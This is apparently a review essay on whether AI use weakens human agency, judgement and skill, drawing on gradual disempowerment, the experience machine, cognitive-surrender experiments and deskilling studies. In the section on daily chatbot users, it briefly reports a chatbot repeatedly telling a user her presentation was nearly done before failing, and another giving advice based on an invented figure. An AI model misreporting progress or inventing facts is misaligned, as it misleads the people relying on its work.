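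When Yang and colleagues trained assistants to increase the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment, bystanders did better in about half of the layouts where they had previously lost out, but users reached fewer goals. A simple sum also lets one person's large gain outweigh another's loss, so Heitzig and Potham give more weight to people with less power. Under one setting of their formula, if four people have one bit of power each, nothing the system does for three of them can make up for taking away the fourth person's only choice.

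### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, extend this worry to humanity as a whole, arguing that people could permanently lose their influence over society without any AI system seizing power. People have some direct control over economies and governments through what they buy and how they vote. They also have influence because these institutions need them. Employers have to offer workers something in return for their labour, and a government that depends on its citizens' taxes has a reason to keep them productive and reasonably content. If AI did most of the work, a government could fund itself by taxing AI companies' profits and would have less reason to listen to its citizens.

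Culture could change in a similar way. Ideas now need people to spread them, which limits how much an idea can harm the people who hold it. If AI systems created and spread much of a society's culture, that limit would weaken. These changes could reinforce one another, since economic power brings political influence and affects what people hear and believe. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people may grow richer while controlling a shrinking share of the economy, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs.

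A person could have accurate beliefs and act on her own values, and so avoid situational disempowerment, but still live in a society that no longer had to take her into account. Making each AI system more obedient might not help. In *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) imagine rival booking systems that make phantom reservations to secure tables for their users. The restaurants' systems respond by overbooking, and although every system does its job, hundreds of people go without dinner while tables stand empty.

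Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment include only feedback that makes matters worse. They describe a society sliding towards catastrophe with no real opposition, although people have often organised to resist or redirect new technologies. Expectations can also change events. For example, customers who wrongly believe a bank is failing can make it fail by withdrawing their money. Jedlička thinks the expectation of powerful AI could lead people to start conflicts as disruptive as the AI itself.

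He is right that the decline is not inevitable. But much of people's power to resist comes from being needed. A strike works because the employer cannot manage without the strikers, and it would achieve little if AI could do their jobs. Resistance would therefore be most effective early on, when people have lost little influence and have the least reason to organise.

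## Does wellbeing require real agency or only the feeling of it?

A person can feel more in charge of her life even as she loses influence over it. A chatbot that helps her with every email and quarrel may give her that feeling whether or not she is getting better at handling them herself. If wellbeing requires real agency, she may be worse off without knowing it, but if it requires only the feeling, the loss of influence does not make her worse off.

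### Autonomy, competence and relatedness

Psychologists have studied the feeling of agency much more than real agency. Most of their evidence comes from work on self-determination theory, developed by Edward Deci and Richard Ryan, who hold that everyone has three psychological needs. The first is autonomy, which here means the sense that one acts willingly and in line with who one is. The second is competence, the sense that one can achieve what one values. The third is relatedness, the sense that one belongs and that others care. A daughter who gladly follows her parents' wishes has autonomy in this sense, much as she would on Frankfurt's account.

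*Clarifying Eudaimonia and Psychological Functioning to Complement Evaluative and Experiential Well-Being* gives three tests of whether something is a psychological need. Satisfying it should make people feel better, frustrating it should make them feel worse, and satisfying it for years should help them function well. A false sense of competence might pass the first two tests but fail the third.

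Autonomy correlates fairly strongly with wellbeing. *General Need for Autonomy and Subjective Well-Being* (Yu, Levesque-Bristol and Maeda, 2017) combined 36 samples from the United States and East Asia, totaling 12,906 people, and found a correlation of 0.46 between autonomy and subjective wellbeing, which covers people's feelings and their satisfaction with life. Squaring that correlation shows that about 21% of the variation in wellbeing goes with variation in autonomy. *Relationships Between Experiences of Autonomy and Well(Ill)-Being for K-12 Youth* (Vite, Patall and Chen, 2024) found a correlation of 0.37 across 74 studies of schoolchildren, or about 14% of the variation. Children who felt that others were thwarting their autonomy also reported more depression, stress and similar problems, with a correlation of 0.34.

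The evidence is against some critics' view that autonomy matters mainly to people in individualistic Western countries. Yu and colleagues found that autonomy and wellbeing had a correlation of 0.48 in the United States and 0.43 in East Asia. Chance could explain that gap, although their analysis had only a 41% chance of detecting a small difference. Vite and colleagues found a stronger link in East Asia (0.45) than in the United States and Canada (0.27), and suggest that autonomy may do more for people who get less of it. *The Contribution of Basic Psychological Need Satisfaction to Psychological Well-Being*, a study of older adults, found that the link was no stronger in France than in China.

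But these correlations do not establish that autonomy causes wellbeing. Being cheerful may make people feel freer, and money or good health could increase both autonomy and wellbeing. People usually rate their own autonomy and wellbeing, so a good mood can raise both scores. Vite and colleagues also found signs that journals had published too few weak results, which would mean the true correlation is smaller than the published one. Studies that follow people over time provide slightly better evidence. *Autonomy support for the academic goal pursuit and subjective well-being of students* found that students with disabilities who had more support for their autonomy later reported greater wellbeing, even after the researchers adjusted for the students' initial wellbeing. The support explained only about 3% of the variation in later wellbeing.

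Even a proven causal link would not show whether wellbeing requires real agency, because the questionnaires measure only whether people feel autonomous. Typical items are "My choices are based on my true interests and values" and "I feel a sense of choice and freedom in the things I undertake." Someone a chatbot had skilfully manipulated could agree with both. People can also feel well supported without performing well. Slemp, Field and Ryan (2024) found that support for people's psychological needs was strongly related to their wellbeing but only weakly to moderately related to their performance.

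### Experiments on control and choice

In 1976, the psychologists Ellen Langer and Judith Rodin arranged for residents on one floor of a nursing home to hear a talk about their responsibility for their own lives. Each resident then chose a plant to look after and an evening to watch a film. Residents on another floor heard that the staff would look after them, and nurses watered their plants. Three weeks later, nurses judged that most people on the first floor had improved and most on the second had declined. The residents on the first floor gained some real control, but the talk may also have made them feel more in control, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of having control from those of feeling it.

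The psychologist Richard Schulz came closer in the same year by sending students to visit nursing-home residents. Residents who decided when the visits took place did better than those whose visitors came at random times, but residents who only knew the times in advance did just as well. After the visits stopped, the residents who had chosen or known the times declined. A person whose sense of control depends on a chatbot might face a similar problem if she lost access to it.

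Believing that one has control can help even when one does not use it. David Glass and Jerome Singer exposed people to bursts of loud noise and told some of them that they could stop it by pressing a button. Hardly anyone pressed it, yet these people coped better with the tasks that followed than those who had not been told this. This is good evidence that the feeling of control helps for an afternoon, but not that it helps over a lifetime.

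More choice can also do harm. In an experiment by Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper, shoppers who saw 24 jams were about a tenth as likely to buy one as shoppers who saw six. A 2010 meta-analysis of 50 experiments on choice overload found an average effect close to zero, so extra options hurt people only in some circumstances. Vite and colleagues report an earlier finding by Iyengar and Lepper that choosing for themselves was less closely tied to motivation and performance for Asian American participants than for white American ones. Self-determination theorists can accept this because a child may willingly let her mother choose. By the same reasoning, an AI assistant may not make its user more autonomous by offering her twenty options instead of three.

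### Nozick's machines

Philosophers have tried to separate the feeling of agency from the reality by imagining a machine that supplies the feeling perfectly. *The Experience Machine* (Nozick, 1974) describes a tank in which a person floats while scientists stimulate her brain to give her any experiences she likes, such as writing a great novel or making a friend. She believes these experiences are real while she is in the tank. Anyone else can enter a tank too, so nobody needs her to stay outside. Hedonists seem committed to saying she should get in, since her life would contain more pleasure, but Nozick expected most people to refuse.

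He gave three reasons for refusing. People want to do certain things, not just to experience doing them. They want to be a certain sort of person, and someone who has spent years in a tank is neither brave nor kind. They also want contact with a reality deeper than anything people have made. He later added that people want to make real choices, and that contact with reality is valuable whether or not they desire it. He did not object to short visits, which might teach people something useful.

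Nozick also imagined a "result machine", which would bring about whatever a person's own efforts would have achieved. It resembles an AI agent much more closely than the experience machine does. If an agent writes a woman's job application and she gets the job, the job is real. She could therefore refuse the experience machine because she wants real results, and still happily use the result machine. Nozick found it disturbing that such machines would live people's lives for them, but her reason for refusing the experience machine doesn't support that objection. She would need another argument for doing things herself.

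### Reversing the choice

In surveys, most people say they would refuse to enter the tank. *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (Weijers, 2013) found that 66 of 79 students would rather stay in reality. Nozick's supporters think the best explanation is that reality is valuable in itself. But many people also have status quo bias, an unreasonable preference for leaving things as they are.

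De Brigard (2010) tested for this bias in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?* by reversing the scenario. He asked students to suppose they had been living in a machine all along and could now leave. If they valued reality above pleasure, most should have wanted to leave. The table compares their answers with those from other versions.

| Study | Choice | Chose reality |
| --- | --- | --- |
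| Weijers | Enter the machine or stay in reality | 84% |
| de Brigard | Stay in the machine or leave for life in a maximum-security prison | 13% |
| de Brigard | Stay in the machine or leave for life as a millionaire in Monaco | 50% |
| Weijers | Best life for a stranger who has spent half his life in each, when the machine is more enjoyable | 45% |
| Rowland | The same stranger, when both lives are equally enjoyable | 90% |

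The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* cites the 13% figure as evidence of status quo bias but does not mention the prison. Only 24 students answered the prison version, and a person who valued reality highly might still prefer an illusion to prison. The millionaire version is better evidence, because half of the students turned down a pleasant real life. But leaving the machine would also mean giving up every relationship they thought they had, so even that choice involves more than reality and pleasure.

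Weijers tried to remove the bias by asking about a stranger called Boris, who had already spent half his life in a machine. A small majority thought he should choose the machine. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, points out that Boris's life in the machine was also far more enjoyable, so people could value reality and still think that this much extra pleasure outweighed it. When Rowland made both lives equally happy, 73 of 81 people chose reality for Boris.

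The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that Rowland didn't let people answer that the two lives were equally good. But people also had to explain their answers, and only one of the 73 said it made no difference, which weakens the objection. A better objection is that Boris lost nothing if they chose reality, so even someone who thought there was only a 1% chance that reality mattered would choose it. Rowland's result therefore suggests that people give reality some weight, but it doesn't show how much.

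Asking philosophers instead would not solve these problems. In *The experience machine and the expertise defense*, Löhr (2018) found that philosophers made similar errors. Among those who chose reality, 46% of philosophers and 39% of other people had not accepted the scenario as described, for example because they worried about their families.

In an earlier version of the Boris scenario, people in the machine made real decisions, whereas in the later version they only felt as if they did. Weijers reports that about 60% of participants chose the machine for Boris in the earlier version, compared with about 55% in the later one. This gap could easily be due to chance, since one group had 124 people and the other about 80, and the groups came from different years. The comparison is therefore no evidence that people care much whether decisions in the machine are real, though a larger experiment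 might find that they do.

The BBC's *'Experience machines'* (2024) describes the other finding, which comes from a study by Hindriks and Douven. About 30% of their participants would have entered the machine, and 53% would have taken a pill that gave them pleasant experiences, but 89% would have taken a pill that improved how well they functioned. Functioning better would presumably feel good too, so people may have wanted both effects. Still, fewer of them would probably want a product if they knew it offered only the feeling.

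### Fifty-one daily chatbot users

Chatbot users rarely know whether they are getting real agency or only the feeling of it. *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (Beacock, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied 51 people in New York, Berlin and Singapore between April and July 2025. The main participants all used a chatbot every day. They recorded short videos about three experiences with AI, then gave two-hour interviews in their homes and offices. In each country, the researchers also interviewed four participants with a friend or relative, and spoke to four participants again later.

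People most often reported a stronger sense of being able to shape their lives. Beacock and colleagues sorted these gains into five dimensions, and most people reported gains in more than one.

| Dimension | What people felt better able to do | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Instrumental | Finish particular tasks | Liam fixed a door after ChatGPT identified a part from his photograph |
| Cognitive | Think clearly and form opinions | Lazar discussed philosophy with AI to structure his thoughts |
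| Affective | Understand and manage emotions | Angela used AI to think clearly when she was angry |
| Relational | Understand and deal with other people | Teddy compared personality profiles to prepare for an interview |
| Structural | Deal with institutions and complex systems | Koh learned how to judge the clinicians who supported an autistic son |

Structural gains were less common than the others. Many participants felt more powerful in their own lives but helpless to influence what AI would do to society. Some also worried about its effect on themselves. Travis was pleased with how AI helped him analyse data, but he caught himself wanting to ask a chatbot to do a simple sum and feared he was "getting dumb".

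People kept using AI even after it made serious errors. Rhonda, a business owner, asked a chatbot to build a presentation for investors. It repeatedly told her the work was nearly done, then failed ten hours before the meeting, and she had to make the presentation herself. She kept using it, partly because she believed AI had helped her recognise spiritual abuse and leave a cult. Sal, a medical student, received investment advice based on an invented figure and laughed it off, saying, "Trust can't be broken because I never had it in the first place."

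These users may have been reasonable, since an unreliable tool can still be worth using if its user catches the important mistakes. But Sal noticed the invented figure only after a long exchange, and she can't take into account mistakes she never notices. A strong feeling of progress could make her less inclined to look for them.

People with unstable lives reported the largest gains. Angela had several jobs, had recently lost a parent and felt estranged from her family and friends. She called her chatbot her personal trainer, nutritionist, adviser and big sister, and said her best friend "used to be my ChatGPT". She credited AI with reversing her prediabetes, helping her leave her partner and getting an abusive manager fired. Nathan, a teacher in Singapore with many friends, used AI mostly for paperwork and lesson plans and noticed much smaller effects.

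Angela may have gained more from the chatbot because she had more problems and less help, in which case it did her a great deal of good. But she also hoped for more from it and had fewer people around her who might have told her when it was wrong, so she may only have felt that she gained more. Both explanations fit what she told the interviewers.

Confidence mattered too. Teddy switched to another chatbot when his usual one got stuck. Lila, who had long doubted herself, had come to believe that anything ChatGPT wrote would be better than her own work. She kept asking it to revise her work emails and then blamed herself for wasting time. Some people who were confident and had stable lives noticed no gain in agency.

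Beacock and colleagues did not measure anyone's abilities, with or without the chatbot. They acknowledge that some gains may be illusory, or may be short-lived while people's long-term abilities decline. Several participants reported concrete results, such as better pay or a repaired door, but without a comparison group we cannot tell which of these AI caused. The sample also left out people who had tried chatbots and given up on them. Google paid for the study and employed several of the researchers, though the researchers reported many failures and worries. The study is good evidence of why people keep using chatbots, but not of whether they become more capable.

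### Feeling more capable while becoming less so

Suppose a manager has used a chatbot for two years to prepare for difficult conversations. He feels much better at them, but he has become worse, even with the chatbot's help, because he recites what he prepared and no longer listens. His staff are too polite to tell him.

A hedonist would compare the pleasure of his new confidence with any unhappiness his mistakes cause him. If the pleasure is greater, he is better off. If his employees are miserable, that is a moral objection to his behavior, but it does not lower his own wellbeing. The hedonist could still advise him to learn the truth, because good employees might eventually leave and he would not know why.

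For a desire theorist, whether he is better off depends on what he wanted. If he wanted to be good at these conversations, he is worse off, although he thinks he has succeeded. If he only wanted to stop dreading them, he is better off. A less common version of the theory counts only whether he believes his desires have come true, so he is better off in both cases. The standard version awkwardly implies that people who want to enter Nozick's tank would have better lives inside it.

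Most objective list theorists would say he has lost something, because he is mistaken about himself and his relationships at work have become shallower. If pleasure is also on the list, his confidence makes up for part of the loss. Theorists who count a good only when the person also enjoys it would not count his skill at conversation, because he has less of it than he thinks. A perfectionist would say his capacity to understand other people has declined, which makes his life worse even if he never cares.

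In practice these theorists would often give him the same advice, because false confidence tends to have unpleasant consequences. They would disagree most if the feeling lasted for the rest of his life without such consequences, so it matters how often that happens.

### A trial of real and felt agency

A randomised trial could test whether wellbeing requires real agency or only the feeling of it. Researchers would give each participant one of four AI assistants. Two would coach users through important tasks, and the other two would do the tasks for them. One assistant in each pair would also regularly remind users of the decisions they had made themselves. The coaching should mainly affect what people can do, and the reminders should mainly affect how capable they feel, but the researchers would have to check that both worked as intended.

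The trial should last at least two years and include many people with lives like Angela's. Every few months, researchers would test what participants could do with and without the assistant, including whether they caught errors planted in its answers. They would also record pay, debts and health, and ask friends or colleagues how participants were doing. About 800 people would have to finish for the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting a modest effect on wellbeing (a fifth of a standard deviation).

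If the reminders raised wellbeing for the whole two years and the coaching made no difference, the feeling would seem to be enough to keep people satisfied. If people who had only felt more capable became less satisfied as their problems grew, real agency would matter at least as a means to wellbeing. Neither result would refute perfectionism, because researchers cannot learn from a satisfaction survey whether something other than satisfaction makes people's lives better. But they could show participants their own test results at the end and ask which assistant they would have chosen. The answers would be useful to a desire theorist, who needs to know what people want once they can distinguish being capable from feeling capable.

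## Does using AI weaken judgement and skill?

Nobody has yet run a trial that long, but researchers have run many shorter experiments. Some test people's judgement while they are using AI, chiefly whether they notice when it is wrong. Others take the AI away and test what people can still do. The same person may do well on one test and badly on the other. A bookkeeper who trusts her software too readily may still be able to do the accounts herself, while one who checks every figure may have forgotten how to prepare them from scratch.

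### Following a chatbot's wrong answers

A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. Psychologists use questions like this, known as the Cognitive Reflection Test, to find out whether people check their first thought. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments in which 1,372 people answered such questions, most of them with ChatGPT built into the page for optional use. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some questions and the tempting wrong answer to others, with a short explanation each time.

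In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and got 45.8% of the questions right. Another 238 could consult the chatbot, and they got 71.0% right when its answer was correct and 31.5% right when its answer was wrong. They consulted it on a little over half of the questions, so these figures include many answers that people worked out on their own. When they did consult it, they followed 93% of its correct answers and 80% of its wrong ones.

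Shaw and Nave call it cognitive surrender when people adopt an AI's answer with little scrutiny instead of using their own intuition and reasoning. In Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), Nave contrasts this with using a calculator, where the person hands over one sum but stays in charge of the reasoning.

The 80% figure overstates how gullible people were. The chatbot's wrong answers were the ones people tend to think of anyway, and people working alone also got more than half of the questions wrong. Some of those who followed a wrong answer may also have checked it and missed the mistake. Wrong advice lowered accuracy by 14.3 percentage points across all questions, but consulting the chatbot was optional, and people did so on only 52.8% of them. If the chatbot affected only the answers of people who consulted it, it turned a right answer into a wrong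 one about 27% of the time (14.3 ÷ 52.8), which is still a lot of harm.

The same results show why relying on AI can be sensible. If the chatbot is right on a fraction *p* of the questions, people who have it get 71.0*p* + 31.5(1 − *p*) per cent right, which is better than people do alone when *p* is above about 36%. Even a chatbot that was wrong half the time would raise their score slightly, to about 51%. The threshold is low because most people are bad at these puzzles. A woman asking what her brother meant by a message knows far more about him than the chatbot does, so it would have to be right much more often to improve on her own judgement.

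People were also poor at telling good help from bad. Access to the chatbot raised their average confidence from 65 to 77 on a 100-point scale, a larger increase than in their accuracy. Those who happened to receive more wrong answers were not reliably less confident.

### Time pressure, rewards and feedback

In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, about half of the 485 participants had only 30 seconds for each question. In the third, about half of the 450 participants received 20 cents for each correct answer, entry in a $20 lottery and immediate feedback on whether they were right. Everyone answered one question without the chatbot for comparison. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, and its last two columns cover only people who consulted the chatbot at least twice.

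| Condition | Without AI | AI right | AI wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No time limit | 46.9% | 80.0% | 20.4% |
| 30 seconds per question | 32.6% | 71.3% | 12.1% |
| No reward or feedback | 42.4% | 77.2% | 26.8% |
| Reward and feedback | 64.2% | 84.8% | 40.6% |

Time pressure made people less accurate in every column, but hurried people with a correct chatbot still did much better than unhurried people with none. Hurrying did not reliably make people more likely to follow wrong advice, but hurried people who rejected it were less likely than unhurried ones to find the right answer themselves.

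People given both rewards and feedback rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, while people given neither rejected 20%. Shaw and Nave reasonably conclude that motivated people surrender less, but motivation improved their unaided work even more. As a result, wrong advice left frequent users 24 points below the unaided score when they had rewards and feedback, and 16 points below it when they did not. This comparison is rough, because each person answered only one question alone and frequent users may differ from everyone else.

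The experiment also cannot separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback. The feedback may have mattered more, because it exposed the chatbot's mistakes within seconds. Outside the laboratory, someone who takes bad advice about a career or a quarrel may not discover the mistake for years, if at all.

Across the three experiments, people who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its mistakes. People who enjoyed thinking hard, or scored well on a short intelligence test, were less likely to. Shaw told Dolan (2026), in *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to “cognitive surrender,” study finds*, that the puzzles demonstrate surrender cleanly but do not cover all the ways people use AI. He and Nave did not test whether anyone reasoned worse afterwards, so their results apply to judgement while using a chatbot, not to lasting ability.

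### Taking the AI away

In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) tested people after they had used AI, in three experiments with 1,222 participants. In the first, they gave 191 people twelve fraction problems and an AI assistant that already had the solutions. Then they removed the assistant without warning and set three more problems. Another 163 people did all fifteen without the assistant. Anyone could skip a problem without affecting their pay, so Liu and colleagues treat skipping as a sign that people were less willing to persist.

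The second experiment repeated the first with some improvements, and the third used reading comprehension questions. The table shows how people did on the last three problems, which everyone had to attempt without AI.

| Experiment | People analysed | Solved: after AI / never had AI | Skipped: after AI / never had AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fractions, first version | 305 | 57% / 74% | 20% / 11% |
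| Fractions, improved version | 585 | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% |

The first result is unreliable because of how Liu and colleagues excluded participants. To remove anyone who could not do fractions, they excluded people who had solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems. But people with the assistant could pass this test by copying its answers. As a result, the analysis kept 185 of the 191 AI users and only 120 of the 163 people who worked alone, so it probably removed many more weak students from the group that worked alone.

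The 43 people missing from the second group could account for the whole difference. If they had solved about one in ten of the final problems, that group's average would have fallen from 74% to 57%, the same as the AI users'. Some of the 43 had only failed an attention check, but one in ten is a plausible score for people who had solved at most two problems out of twelve.

Liu and colleagues acknowledged the problem and fixed it in the second experiment by testing everyone on three easy fractions before the AI became available. They then excluded similar shares of both groups, 11.7% and 12.9%. The gap in problems solved shrank from 17 points to 6, and chance could easily explain the remaining difference in skipping. The smaller gap is better evidence, and it persisted when they compared only people who had solved all three easy fractions.

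The reading experiment was the smallest of the three but found larger effects on both measures. Any answer given in under five seconds counted as a skip, because nobody could have read the texts in that time.

Liu and colleagues suggest that people get used to instant answers, which makes unaided work feel slower and harder. They also think people who rarely struggle with a problem never find out what they are capable of. Both explanations are plausible, but annoyance could also be the cause. Someone who has just lost a helper without warning, and will be paid the same whatever she does, has little reason to work through another fraction. Liu and colleagues tested everyone immediately. Testing the same people a day later would help to show whether they were briefly annoyed or had become less willing to persist.

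### Practising with AI and learning less

The people who worked without AI in these experiments had also just practised more. The AI users may have done worse because they learned less, not because they lost what they already knew. The same may be true in several other experiments.

Bastani and colleagues (2025) studied about 1,000 high-school students over one term. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) reports that, compared with students who practised without AI, those with unrestricted access to GPT-4 did 48% better in mathematics practice but scored 17% lower in a later exam taken without it. A teacher who saw only the practice work would have misjudged how much these students had learned. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (Trattner, 2026) reports that another group, who used an AI tutor designed to support their own steps towards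 an answer, largely avoided this harm.

Adults learning a skill for work can have the same problem. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with a Python library, a collection of ready-made code, that none of them had used before. Half had an AI assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a 27-point quiz without AI. Those who had used the assistant scored 4.15 points lower (about 15 percentage points, though the paper gives the difference as 17%). They were not significantly faster either, partly because some spent up to 11 minutes composing questions.

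The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. Programmers without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and probably learned from having to fix them. This matters if people are to supervise code that AI writes, because supervising it is mostly finding errors. But the quiz came straight after the tasks and covered one library that everyone had first used within the past hour. Shen and Tamkin measured how much people learned about that library, not whether experienced programmers forget what they know.

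*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller negative effect when people had to give up points for help. The study analysed 124 people doing puzzles in which they used five clues to put six objects in order. Each solved puzzle earned one point. In the middle part of the experiment, two of the three groups could ask for the correct position of one object in exchange for 0.1 or 0.18 points. The help came from a simulated AI that was always right, and 33 of the 82 people who could use it never did.

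In the final part, when no one had help, all three groups were equally accurate. People who had been offered cheap help took about 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 87 for those offered expensive help and 92 for those offered none. Correct placements per minute had risen since the beginning in every group, by 1.95 without AI, 1.66 with expensive help and 1.32 with cheap help.

These differences are in the direction a critic of AI would expect, but the evidence for some of them is weak. Wu and colleagues used a lenient statistical test for the difference in improvement, which would not have been significant under a stricter conventional test. The clearest result is the extra time per puzzle. If easy access to help did weaken learning here, it slowed people's progress but did not stop it.

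### Ten years of mathematics exercises

Experiments like these last an hour or a term. Rismanchian and colleagues looked for effects in several years of records from ALEKS, an online mathematics platform. Most of the researchers work for McGraw Hill, which owns ALEKS. They compared word problems, which a student can paste into a chatbot, with problems that require moving points and lines on a graph. If students were using chatbots to avoid work, time spent on word problems should have fallen after ChatGPT's release in late 2022, while time spent on graph problems stayed much the same.

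Over eleven quarters, the time college students spent on word problems fell by 26.9% relative to graph problems. The fall was 31.3% in high school and 9.0% in middle school, with no detectable change among ten- and eleven-year-olds, who presumably had less freedom to use chatbots. In a related placement test, students also sped up on word problems, but only when unsupervised. It is hard to explain this pattern by anything other than AI use.

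Working faster may not mean learning less, so Rismanchian and colleagues also examined 6,698 answers to randomly assigned questions in supervised tests. The odds of answering a word problem correctly fell by 25% relative to graph problems. A student who would previously have had a 60% chance of getting such a question right would now have a chance of about 53%. In unsupervised tests the odds rose by 85%, which again suggests that students were getting help.

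The data are compatible with a fall of between 2% and 44%, so the 25% figure is imprecise. The researchers could not see who had used AI and inferred it from the type of problem and the timing. The supervised answers came from a separate set of records, so the researchers did not follow the same students from hurried homework to a failed test. Those records also begin in 2020, when the pandemic had disrupted schooling. The result fits the experiment by Bastani and colleagues and makes it more likely that something similar is happening in ordinary study, but it could not establish this alone.

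Trattner describes a working paper by Strömberg and colleagues (2026) that followed 26,811 Chinese secondary-school pupils through 30 months of records. The paper estimated that after pupils adopted AI, their homework marks rose, but their closed-book exam marks fell and their entrance exam results worsened. The pupils adopted AI at different times and for their own reasons, so the estimates are reliable only if early and late adopters would otherwise have progressed alike.

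### Doctors who already had the skill

To find out whether people lose an ability, researchers have to study people who already have it. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI into colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. The AI marks possible growths on the screen. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

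*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues in which 19 experienced doctors performed 1,443 colonoscopies without AI. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients before AI was introduced and 22.4% afterwards. This fall of 6 percentage points is worrying because it could mean missed cancers. But the researchers did not assign procedures to AI at random, so the patients examined without it in the later months may have differed from the earlier ones, or detection may have changed for seasonal or other reasons.

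A Norwegian trial has since found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often the doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
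| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Neither group changed significantly between the first phase and the last, after adjustment for differences among patients. Six of the 13 doctors got worse, five got better and two stayed the same, which is roughly what one would expect from chance alone.

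The two studies may not contradict each other. The Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients when researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may disappear once doctors go back to searching without AI. Alternatively, the experienced Norwegian doctors may never have come to rely on the AI, since it didn't improve their results even while they were using it.

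The Norwegian trial was large enough that, among its experienced doctors, a lasting loss as big as the Polish estimate, a 31% fall in the odds of finding a growth, looks unlikely. The margin of error ran from a 24% fall to a 12% rise, so a smaller loss is possible. The trial also has weaknesses. Three of the less experienced doctors performed 25 or fewer procedures in the last phase. That group's last phase came about 17 months after its first, on average, and the experience gained in between could have hidden a loss.

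Some doctors may even learn from the AI. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, studied six doctors retrospectively and concluded that training with AI had improved their later work. Six doctors are too few for a firm conclusion, but a system that repeatedly points out growths a beginner has missed could well teach her what to look for.

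### Lessons from AI tutors

Evidence from education is more mixed than experiments on unrestricted chatbots suggest. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, 274 people worked on four areas of mathematics. Those given hints written by ChatGPT improved by 17%, compared with 1.85% for those given no help. The gains from hints written by human tutors did not differ significantly from the gains from ChatGPT's hints.

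In 2026, Google DeepMind reported a randomised trial in Sierra Leone in which eight weeks of teacher-led lessons with its Gemini tutor raised mathematics scores by 0.26 standard deviations. That gain would move an average pupil to about the 60th percentile, and it was more than a year of typical progress there. Stronger students gained most. Because Google DeepMind makes the tutor, an independent replication would be useful.

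*The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring* (2026) reports the opposite result from a trial with 30 instructors at a US university. Between sections of the same course, access to an AI tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations, enough to move an average student to about the 36th percentile. In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) found small gains in 18 Tennessee middle schools that used Khan Academy's exercises with an AI tutor. The exercises alone produced similar gains, probably because students seldom used the tutor.

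The trials differ in too many ways to tell which difference mattered. The pupils in Sierra Leone were younger, had a teacher directing the sessions and may have had less other help. The university students could use the tutor when they liked. A good tutor helps a student who would otherwise get no explanation more than one who would have worked out the answer alone.

A Stanford review, which Education Week covered in November 2026, found 1,686 papers on AI and learning, of which only 52 could test cause and effect. In those studies, students generally learned more when AI gave them explanations or practice than when it did the work for them, but neither use helped consistently. An explanation doesn't guarantee learning, because a student can read a clear explanation of a proof, feel that she has understood it and be unable to reproduce it the next day.

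### Answers, explanations and who goes first

Some experiments recorded how people used AI, which may help explain why the results vary. Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the programmers and sorted 24 of those who had AI into six groups by how they used it.

| What they did | People | Time | Quiz score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Asked for code and pasted it in | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
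| Kept asking AI to fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Got the code first, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern in their improved fractions experiment. People who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems, compared with 76% of those who had asked for hints or clarification. Both groups had done about equally well on the easy fractions at the start.

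People chose for themselves how to use the AI, so those who asked for explanations may have done better because they were more interested, rather than because explanations protect learning. Liu and colleagues' results support this suspicion. People who had the assistant but said they never used it solved 89% of the final problems, compared with 77% for people who were never offered it. An assistant they didn't use cannot have taught them fractions, so they were probably keener or more able than the easy test showed. The experiment by Bastani and colleagues is stronger evidence, because the researchers decided which students got the tutor that supported students' own work.

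Many teachers would also advise students to try a problem before asking for help. Similarly, Shaw suggests that people who want to protect their skills form their own answer first, then use AI to challenge or refine it. In a study by Wu and colleagues, people who spent a larger share of their time working before they asked for help improved more, which offers some support for this advice. Once the researchers accounted for this and initial ability, the number of requests made no detectable difference.

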